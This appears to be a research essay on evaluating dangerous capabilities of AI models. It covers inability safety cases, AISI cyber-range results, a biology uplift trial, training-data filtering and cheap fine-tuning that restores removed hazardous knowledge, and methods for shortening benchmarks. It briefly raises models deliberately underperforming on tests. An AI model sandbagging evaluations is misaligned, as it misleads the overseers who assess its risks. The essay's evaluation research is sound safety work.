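*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of AI systems into four groups. The simplest is the inability argument, that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. The others rely on safeguards, the system's good behaviour, or the advice of other AI systems.

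The inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users, or the AI system itself, could use to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that can't do them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do the proxy tasks.
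5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with users and the system.

The second premise, that the proxy task is a necessary step, is easy to assert but hard to satisfy, as some of Clymer and colleagues' examples show. For an AI system that survives on the internet by earning money, the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. But a system could earn money elsewhere. For an AI system that helps a terrorist with a bioweapon, the proxy task is to score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development. But a system that scores 45% might still know the answers that a particular terrorist needs.

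The third and fourth premises concern elicitation. Members of the red team can do the proxy tasks themselves and train the system to imitate them. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the tasks, at least by the methods they demonstrated. But the system might have succeeded by a different method, or the demonstrations might have been too few or too similar. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because this training strengthens behaviour that already earns a reward and does little to make a system look for new approaches.

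The fifth premise is hardest to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A developer that keeps the weights secure can at least continue testing the model and withdraw it if it improves.

Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will miss some strategies, so they want a margin of safety, where the system also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. They think an inability argument with a large margin can give strong assurance. But they rate it as scaling poorly to more capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

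### From a risk model to a threshold

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of argument to cyberattacks. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. At each stage they add a side-claim needed to infer the broader claim from the narrower ones.

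A risk model in this template combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find or exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver attacks a computer system to retrieve hidden text. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The AI model has to stay below a separate threshold on each set. Requiring both seems sensible, since an attacker who already knows of a flaw needs help only with exploiting it.

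| Stage | Claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The AI model poses no unacceptable risk in any of the chosen scenarios | The developer has chosen the right scenarios, including the easiest |
| Proxy tasks | The AI model stays below the threshold on both sets of puzzles | The puzzles and thresholds are good enough that staying below them rules out the scenario |
| Evaluation | The AI model scored below the thresholds in each form of test | The forms of test cover how attackers would use it, and elicitation was adequate |

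Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the harmful scenarios that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that can't enable these is unlikely to enable anything worse. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that scenarios have much the same order of difficulty for AI models as for people. The earlier evidence on maths questions and puzzles gives reason to doubt that. The order may also depend on the user, since a model whose explanations are too terse to help a novice might save an expert weeks of work.

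The template also uses two different standards for a proxy task. Goemans and colleagues define it as a task on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability, but their side-claim about proxy tasks requires that failure implies the scenario is of no concern. They would accept puzzles that resemble the necessary steps of an attack, or that strongly predict success at essential tasks for some other reason. Only the first kind gives an argument from necessity, because the second relies on an observed correlation.

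To set a threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles with only an internet search to help them. If the volunteers tested are less motivated than real attackers, the threshold will be too low and a harmless model may exceed it. Unusually skilled "apprentices" will make the threshold too high, so a dangerous model may stay below it.

Goemans and colleagues list several other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks that their model does badly on. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret. A state might have better data for fine-tuning than the evaluators do. Because abilities interact, scores on separate tasks, even taken together, may be a poor measure of what a model can do in a real attack. The inability argument does not cover new kinds of attack, so developers have to monitor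 for them after release.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

### Other routes and outside help

A step is necessary only if there is no way around it. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, in which AISI planted no route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

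AISI had expected an attacker to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking into those machines. A model that couldn't break into them might therefore still have taken over the network, and real networks contain configuration errors too.

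Even when a task can't be done without a certain step, a person or a tool may do that step for the model, as a user does for a chatbot that can't hold a pipette. To use this argument about misuse, a developer therefore has to find a step that neither the model nor the user can do, and that the user can't get done some other way.

Which steps are necessary depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues recommend separate tests for someone who chats with a model and for someone with the technical skill to build an agent around it. The agent might be more capable than the attacker using the model directly. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker, and it expects that human guidance could improve their results.

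### Whether a strong ability makes up for a weak one

Being weak at a necessary step may also matter less than expected. For example, someone who programs poorly but reasons well may find a solution that needs little programming. If strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, a low score on the weaker one doesn't set a firm limit on performance at the whole task.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, studied this with 17 models available in 2024. They wrote 100 prompts for each of seven abilities, such as coding, reasoning and understanding images, and 100 for each of seven pairs of abilities. GPT-4o graded the answers, using example answers that human experts had rated. In 58 cases, a model was clearly better at one ability in a pair than at the other. Its score on the combined tasks was lower than both separate scores in 38 of these cases,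 and between them but closer to the weaker one in the other 20.

The 38 cases are hard to interpret because the combined prompts may have been harder. The comparison of Spanish and reasoning mostly avoids this problem, because its combined prompts are translations of the reasoning prompts. Of the 17 models, 15 were worse at reasoning than at Spanish. On average, the combined scores were only 1.6 points out of 100 lower than the reasoning scores, and five models did slightly better on the combined prompts. One would expect the scores to be this close if good Spanish can't make up for weak reasoning.

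The tool-use results fit a strict limit less well. Only the three Llama models took the tool-use tests, and tool use was each model's weakest ability. On tasks that combined tool use with coding or reasoning, all six of their scores were 1.7 to 4.8 points higher than their tool-use scores. The combined prompts may have required easier tool use, or the models may have received partial credit for good code. In either case, an evaluator could not have treated the tool-use score as a ceiling on the combined scores.

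Zhong and colleagues also gave two of the models instructions meant to improve one ability at a time and measured the effect on the combined tasks. In ten comparisons, one ability in the pair improved while the other got worse. In nine of those, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. This is better evidence than the scores alone, though many of the changes were only a few points.

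For 2024 models answering single prompts, the weaker ability usually predicted the result well. But the scores are averages of graded answers, and an inability argument holds only if the model fails at the dangerous task every time or nearly every time. Agents that can make many attempts and choose their own methods also have more chances to work around a weakness.

A more recent comparison of two agents gives less support to the idea that the weakest skill limits the overall result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that test evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It also completed an attack scenario that no OpenAI model had completed before. Evasion was the weakest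 of these skills and hardly changed, yet the overall result improved. The scenario may not have required much evasion, or evading detection about half the time may have been enough.

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, where evasion may matter more. But GPT-6 Astra later solved Zero Energy, which is also a hardened network, though the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack, so it tested only part of what evasion involves.

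### What a stalled attack showed

Before Zero Energy, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The steps form a sequence, so a model that gets stuck partway can't finish the attack by the intended route.

AISI reported results for The Last Ones and for Cooling Tower, another simulated attack, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

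| Month | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts; average of 16 steps | Not completed |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10; average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps doesn't show that it lacked a skill needed for step 17. A model that always got stuck after step 16 would average 16 steps and never finish. But a model with a 95.3% chance of passing each step, whose attempts ended at the first failure, would also average 16 steps. It would finish about one attempt in five and have a 9% chance of no successes in ten attempts. Real agents can often retry a step, so this example is simplified, but it shows why evaluators need to know where each attempt ended. If all ten ended at the same step, a missing skill would be a plausible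 explanation.

Even without that information, ten failures put an upper limit of about 26% on the model's chance of finishing, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to one version of the model with one set of tools and a budget of 100 million tokens (units of text). AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached that budget, and it expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger one.

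A stall also provides no direct evidence about later steps, because the model never attempts them. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. When Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A human attacker skilled at breaking into office networks could have taken it past that point. To test the later steps, evaluators would have to start the model there, as in the four-stage Gemini test described earlier.

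But a failure on these networks is more informative about real attacks than a success. AISI notes that the simulated attacks begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that can't take over such a network would probably find a similar but well-defended one even harder, though it might still break into a poorly run network that has an easier route.

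The conclusions were soon outdated. By the time AISI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had not finished The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had already finished it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so soon afterwards, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May report. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but a newer version of the same model completed it about a month later. A safety case based on that failure would have needed revision even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

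The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts each time. If it was real, the underlying change may still have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A model that usually fails to finish a long attack may therefore need only a small improvement at each step to finish most of the time.

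According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. It seems that even specialists who know a task well can't reliably predict how long models will keep failing it.

### Why success at a step doesn't show the danger

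A model that can do a necessary step may still be unable to do the whole task. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest single tasks, each of which AISI estimates takes experts at least eight hours. A newer version of the model still failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack. Separate tasks hardly test whether a model can choose among skills, combine them and recover from mistakes over a long period, as an attack requires.

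The gap can be larger when a person has to carry out the model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial of this situation. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, and gave both groups eight weeks to attempt the tasks. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, including some on which leading models outperform experts, and used them with their safety classifiers turned off.

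The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

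The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without language models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Some benefit is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

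Records of participants' activity suggest some reasons why the models' knowledge didn't help more. When people asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not have known enough to notice such mistakes or to ask good follow-up questions. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

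The trial also contained a necessary step. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so failing at cell growth ruled out finishing. Across both groups, 95 people grew cells successfully, but only nine of them (about 9%) completed the core sequence.

The trial used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A December 2025 announcement from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more definite about the benefit. It says AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them, but it gives no success rates. Easier tasks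 or better support for users could explain the difference.

A developer could cite the trial to argue that high scores on biology questions don't prove that a model is dangerous, but not to show that a model can't help, because even for the 2025 models the data are consistent with a more than twofold increase in success.

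## What breaks the link between capabilities

When the link between two capabilities breaks, an evaluator who relies on the easier test may miss a danger or get a false alarm, in which a high score leads to a costly test that finds nothing. Most of the causes below mainly produce one of these mistakes, but filtering the training data can produce both.

### Specialised models

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its general index, the ECI, despite being very capable in their own domain. Some can't get a score at all, because Epoch requires results from at least four benchmarks and a model that processes only DNA sequences can't answer questions written in English. An evaluator who skipped the biology tests because of a low or missing general score could miss a dangerous capability.

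Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared Evo 2, an openly available model trained on genomes, with Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with the same number of layers. For each model they fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from the activity inside the network. One probe predicted how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, and another how lethal influenza strains are to mice. The correlation between the probes' predictions and laboratory results was 53% higher for Evo 2 than for Llama on mutations, and 77% higher on lethality.

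Llama was easy to beat because its training did not include DNA sequences. Evo 2's best correlations were only 0.16 and 0.46, and Wei and colleagues don't think anyone could readily exploit abilities at this level. But Evo 2 still did better than Llama at both tasks, even though it can't take a general exam.

Experts can get much more out of specialised models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 study in which researchers used fine-tuned genome models to design viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 were viable. The work also required DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so it isn't evidence that a novice could make a human pathogen this way.

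Fine-tuning can turn a model into a specialist after an evaluator has tested it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. In the 650-million-parameter models, this closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in prediction error on viral proteins, while the error on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. A test of general protein modelling would have shown a slight decline, even though the improvement on viral proteins was more than ten times as large.

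### Filtered training data

Developers can also remove hazardous documents before training, which leaves general ability high and hazardous knowledge low. Inferring hazardous knowledge from a good general score can then cause a false alarm.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. They then tested the models on WMDP questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the other options.

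| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. On average across the two tests, the filter removed about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General performance fell by half a point, so an evaluator who saw only the general scores would have had no reason to expect a difference in hazardous knowledge.

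Filtering can also hide a danger, because a model that fails a knowledge test may still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. But a model might still save a novice a lot of time by explaining a technical paper.

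Fine-tuning might restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same figures as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run would cost about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

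Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance in their own protein models, and it cost $47 to $79 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues got a similar result with Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. About 29 hours of fine-tuning on one high-end chip raised the correlation between the model's predictions and measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. But fine-tuning on one group of viruses helped much less with distantly related species than with closely related ones.

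Combining filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge may make that knowledge more expensive to recover. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter model treated this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one that was only filtered. Nobody has shown that the same multiple applies to O'Brien and colleagues' model, but if it did, a $50 fine-tuning run would cost $1,000. That might put off a casual user but probably not a determined group.

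The gap between general and hazardous ability may also widen as models grow. From the smallest to the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231). Judging filtered models by their general scores would therefore overstate how much their ability on viral proteins improves with size.

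The average also hides differences between viruses. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. An evaluator who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that the filter had protected against both. But the unfiltered model may never have been good at influenza, since in a separate test filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had been best.

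### A domain that pulls ahead

Even without specialised models, progress in one domain can outpace general progress. An evaluator who uses a general score to decide whether to test that domain would then miss the danger.

Cybersecurity in 2026 may be an example of one capability improving faster than general capability. AISI tracks how long human experts need for the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's general index kept to about its earlier pace. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 points, and in September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September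 2024.

A steady rise in points can describe the same progress as repeated doubling. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon for software tasks. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This is close to AISI's estimate of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, and slightly faster than the 4.7 months for cyber tasks. So until early 2026, cyber ability seems to have grown at about the same rate as general ability, and the evidence that it pulled ahead comes from the last two models.

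Those models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's series, so the series can't show how far ahead they were. Epoch AI's cyber index gives a better estimate. It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, compared with the seven-month lead described earlier for Mythos Preview. If a model were on trend in general ability but seven months ahead in cybersecurity, its general score would understate its cyber ability by about 8 points.

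Mythos Preview may have been above trend in general ability. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's general progress in two months. But thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was above the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry, because Claude had been behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether that analysis is meaningful. If Mythos Preview did improve greatly in general ability, its cyber results are weaker evidence of a broken link between capabilities.

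The comparison is therefore better evidence of a one-off jump in cyber ability than of a lasting difference in pace. But it does show that a general index can stay on trend even when cyber ability does not. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so a jump confined to cyber ability would barely affect it.

Even cybersecurity may be too broad to treat as one capability. Epoch found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting known software flaws, but not that it was much better at finding flaws. Companies recorded far more serious flaws after its release, but they were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false positives, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. An evaluator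 who tested only flaw-finding might have missed the jump in exploitation.

CSIS suggests that cybersecurity would lead because the work takes place entirely on computers and developers can easily check whether code works, which makes it easier to train models on. Biology has more physical obstacles. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In the laboratory trial described earlier, however, people with language models were not significantly more likely to complete the work. A written biology test is thus more likely to cause a false alarm than a test in which a cyber agent carries out the attack itself.

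### Changes after the test

When a model fails a test, it does so with particular tools, a particular budget and a limited number of attempts. If it later gets more tools, a larger budget or more attempts, the failure may no longer be good evidence of what it can't do, and the likely error is to overlook a dangerous capability.

AISI's cyber series caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, which AISI acknowledges understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under the cap, but succeeded every time without it.

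Recent models benefit most from larger budgets. Suppose an evaluator has learned from older models that removing a budget cap adds ten percentage points, and so estimates that a model scoring 30% with the cap would score 40% without it. A newer model's score without the cap could be much higher than 40%.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's cyber analysis count only single attempts, but OpenAI counts a security puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts works, and a simulated network if any of 16 does. A model with an independent 10% chance per attempt would succeed 10% of the time with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16. An evaluator who compared an easy test scored on one attempt with a hard test scored on 16 might think the model had the stronger capability without the weaker one.

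Developers may also change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing power to produce an answer. Epoch thinks some of the confusion over Mythos Preview arose because two versions shared the name. The early one was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. An evaluator who records only a model's name could therefore rely on a test of a weaker version.

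### Training on the cheap benchmark

If a developer trains a model on tasks like those in the cheap benchmark, the score can rise without much change in the dangerous capability, and the direct result is a false alarm. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of openly available models do this more aggressively, which would make those models' general scores too high.

A model may score well without relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting this to suppress hazardous knowledge, but the documents often raised their filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology tests. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the tests.

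This kind of training can cause evaluators to miss dangers if they use the inflated scores to set a cut-off. Suppose models with the dangerous capability would normally score about 60% on the screening test, but practice has raised existing models' scores to 75%. A cut-off of 65% would look safe, but a new model with the same capability and no such practice would score about 60% and skip the full test.

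### Weak elicitation

Evo 2 also shows how weak elicitation can lead evaluators to miss a danger. Its correlation of 0.034 came from the usual method for such models, which scores each mutated sequence by the probability the model assigns to it. Earlier work had cited its poor result as evidence that the model contained little information about mutations in human viruses. The probe that Wei and colleagues fitted reached 0.159 on a similar set of mutations without changing the model.

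Some of that improvement came from the probe, which had learned from 5,600 measured mutations. With the same kind of probe, Llama reached about 0.10, so perhaps two-thirds of Evo 2's result did not depend on training on genomes. The rest suggests that Evo 2 contained relevant information the usual method had missed.

The influenza lethality test shows more clearly that a model can be bad at predicting a virus's sequence and still have information about how lethal the virus is. Evaluators often use sequence prediction as a proxy, assuming that a model that does it badly can't know much about the virus. A short period of fine-tuning made Evo 2 much better at predicting influenza sequences but raised its best correlation with lethality by only about 5%. So before fine-tuning, when it was still bad at predicting the sequences, the model already had most of the information about lethality that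 the probe could find.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which would make a low score misleading even if the evaluator's methods were good.

### Checks for a broken link

When the link between capabilities breaks, a model's score on a benchmark is often far from what an evaluator would predict from its general ability. Epoch's index makes such predictions with the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Suppose a model's general capability is 140, a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale is 150, and the slope is 0.1. The predicted score is 27%. If the model scores 60%, it performs on that benchmark like a model with a capability of about 154. At 14 points of progress a year, that is a year ahead of its general level.

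A score far above the prediction may mean that the model is specialised or that its developer trained it on similar tasks. To tell which, an evaluator can test the same knowledge in another format. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had models rate each answer separately. If the advantage disappears, the model had probably learned the test. If it remains, the evaluator should run the costly test even if the general score is low.

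A score far below the prediction may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test failed to bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues' work suggests a way to tell which. They fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' hazardous-biology scores stayed low, but scores quickly recovered in models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the processing of harmful text after the model has learned it. If a score recovers after harmless training, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

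Evaluators can also rerun a failed test with larger budgets. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, they haven't found the model's limit.

Some large gaps will be due to chance. An evaluator who checks 20 models in five domains and flags every score outside a 90% range will flag about ten of the 100 scores even if nothing is wrong. A gap is more convincing if it appears on several benchmarks in the same domain. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks before it gives a model a domain score.

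The check also needs a test in the dangerous domain, even if only a quick one. Epoch had to add 34 cyber benchmarks before it could compare models' cyber ability with their general ability. It also rescales each domain's index to rise at the general pace, so the comparison can reveal a sudden jump but not a domain that gains a little on the others every year. Finding a gradual lead requires a measure independent of the general index, such as AISI's record of how long the tasks take human experts.

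## Estimating a long test suite from a short one

Checking for a broken link requires at least a quick test in each dangerous domain. Researchers have done a lot of work on making tests quicker, mostly by using correlations. If models that get one question right nearly always get another right, there is little point in asking both. Some methods drop questions from a test, and others drop whole tests and predict the missing scores.

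### Choosing a few questions

The simplest way to shorten a test is to ask a random sample of its questions. If a model would get 70% of a very long test right, its score on 100 random questions will be off by about 3.7 points on average. Reducing the average error to 2 points takes about 330 questions.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, got the error down to about 2 points with only 100 questions. Their method has six steps:

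1. Collect the question-by-question results of models that have already taken the whole test.
2. Fit an item response model to these results, which gives each question a difficulty and a set of weights for the abilities it draws on.
3. Group the questions into 100 clusters with similar difficulties and weights, and keep the question nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Give the new model those 100 questions, and count each answer in proportion to the size of its cluster. This gives one estimate of the full score.
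5. Use the same answers to estimate the new model's abilities, and from these its chance of getting each remaining question right. The actual answers and these chances together give another estimate.
6. Take a weighted average of the two estimates.

The weight on the cluster estimate is b² / (b² + s²/(4n)), where n is the number of questions asked, s² is the variance of single answers, and b is the typical error of the item response model's predictions. If b is 0.03 and s² is 0.2, the weight is 0.35 with 30 questions and 0.64 with 100, so the tested model's own answers count for more as it answers more questions.

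The table shows how much Maia Polo and colleagues could shorten four benchmarks while keeping the average error at about 2 points.

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions in short version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 100 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 29,000 | 600 |
| HELM | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 |

On MMLU, the error was at most 4 points for 98 of 99 test models, and the exception was a very weak model. The method was nearly as accurate on 40 models fine-tuned for particular fields, such as biology, finance or code. However, these results are for the overall MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 100-question version has fewer than two questions per subject on average, and outstanding knowledge of one subject would barely change the score.

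*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris et al., 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks, with 28,632 questions in total, to less than 3% of their combined length. Scores estimated from the short version had a root mean square error of 1.24 points on a single benchmark and 0.58 on the total, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging six of them would reduce 1.24 to 0.51. A short suite can therefore estimate the total very well and still be noticeably wrong about a single benchmark.

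Choosing the questions carefully seems to matter less than one might expect. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions for each new model. The combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* had an error 30% lower than that of the plain average of a random sample. A simpler method had an error 37% lower. It picks the 50 questions at random, then uses earlier models' results to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the answers.

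More recent work also favours random selection. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) presents BestRand, which looks for a random subset that closely matches the full results of a few models. It needs only five fully tested models and stays competitive with the best alternatives when hundreds or thousands are available. *Zipbench* (2026) uses a different method to reduce SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 4,326 questions to 274, with an average error of 1.4 points.

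These methods do much worse when the new model is better than the ones used to fit them. When Zhang and colleagues used weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest, most methods were no better than taking the new model's average score on a random sample of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated this kind of test, using the bottom 50% or 70% of models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The plain average beat every other method except one introduced by Zhang and colleagues, whose advantage was within the margin of error. That method predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects the predictions using the questions the model has answered.

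Maia Polo and colleagues found that their estimates lost little accuracy on newer models, but newer models are not always stronger, and some of those tested were released within three weeks of each other. They expect larger errors after a rapid rise in capabilities, or for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones.

The plain average of a random sample is less precise for models that resemble earlier ones, but its accuracy doesn't depend on that resemblance, so it is better suited to detecting an ability that no earlier model had.

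### Choosing each question during the test

An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far, as some computerised exams for people do. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. The program starts with an estimate of the model's ability, asks the question that would reveal most about it, updates the estimate, and repeats. For a question with slope a that the model has a chance P of answering correctly, the information is:

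I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P is 50%, because we learn little from an answer that was almost certain in advance. With a slope of 1, a question at 50% provides 0.25 units of information and one at 5% provides about 0.05, so it takes about five of the harder questions to learn as much as from one at 50%.

The calculation requires slopes and difficulties estimated from earlier models. Hofmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that if the new model is better than all of those, the test quickly reaches questions that no earlier model got right, and the data can't show which of these are harder than others. They recommend updating the estimates regularly.

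Adaptive testing could also miss a specialist. If the program chooses questions using a single estimate of ability, a model that does badly on common questions will get easier ones next and may never get the expert virology questions it could answer. Running a separate adaptive test in each dangerous domain would reduce this problem, but those tests could still miss narrower skills within a domain.

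### Shortening tests of agents

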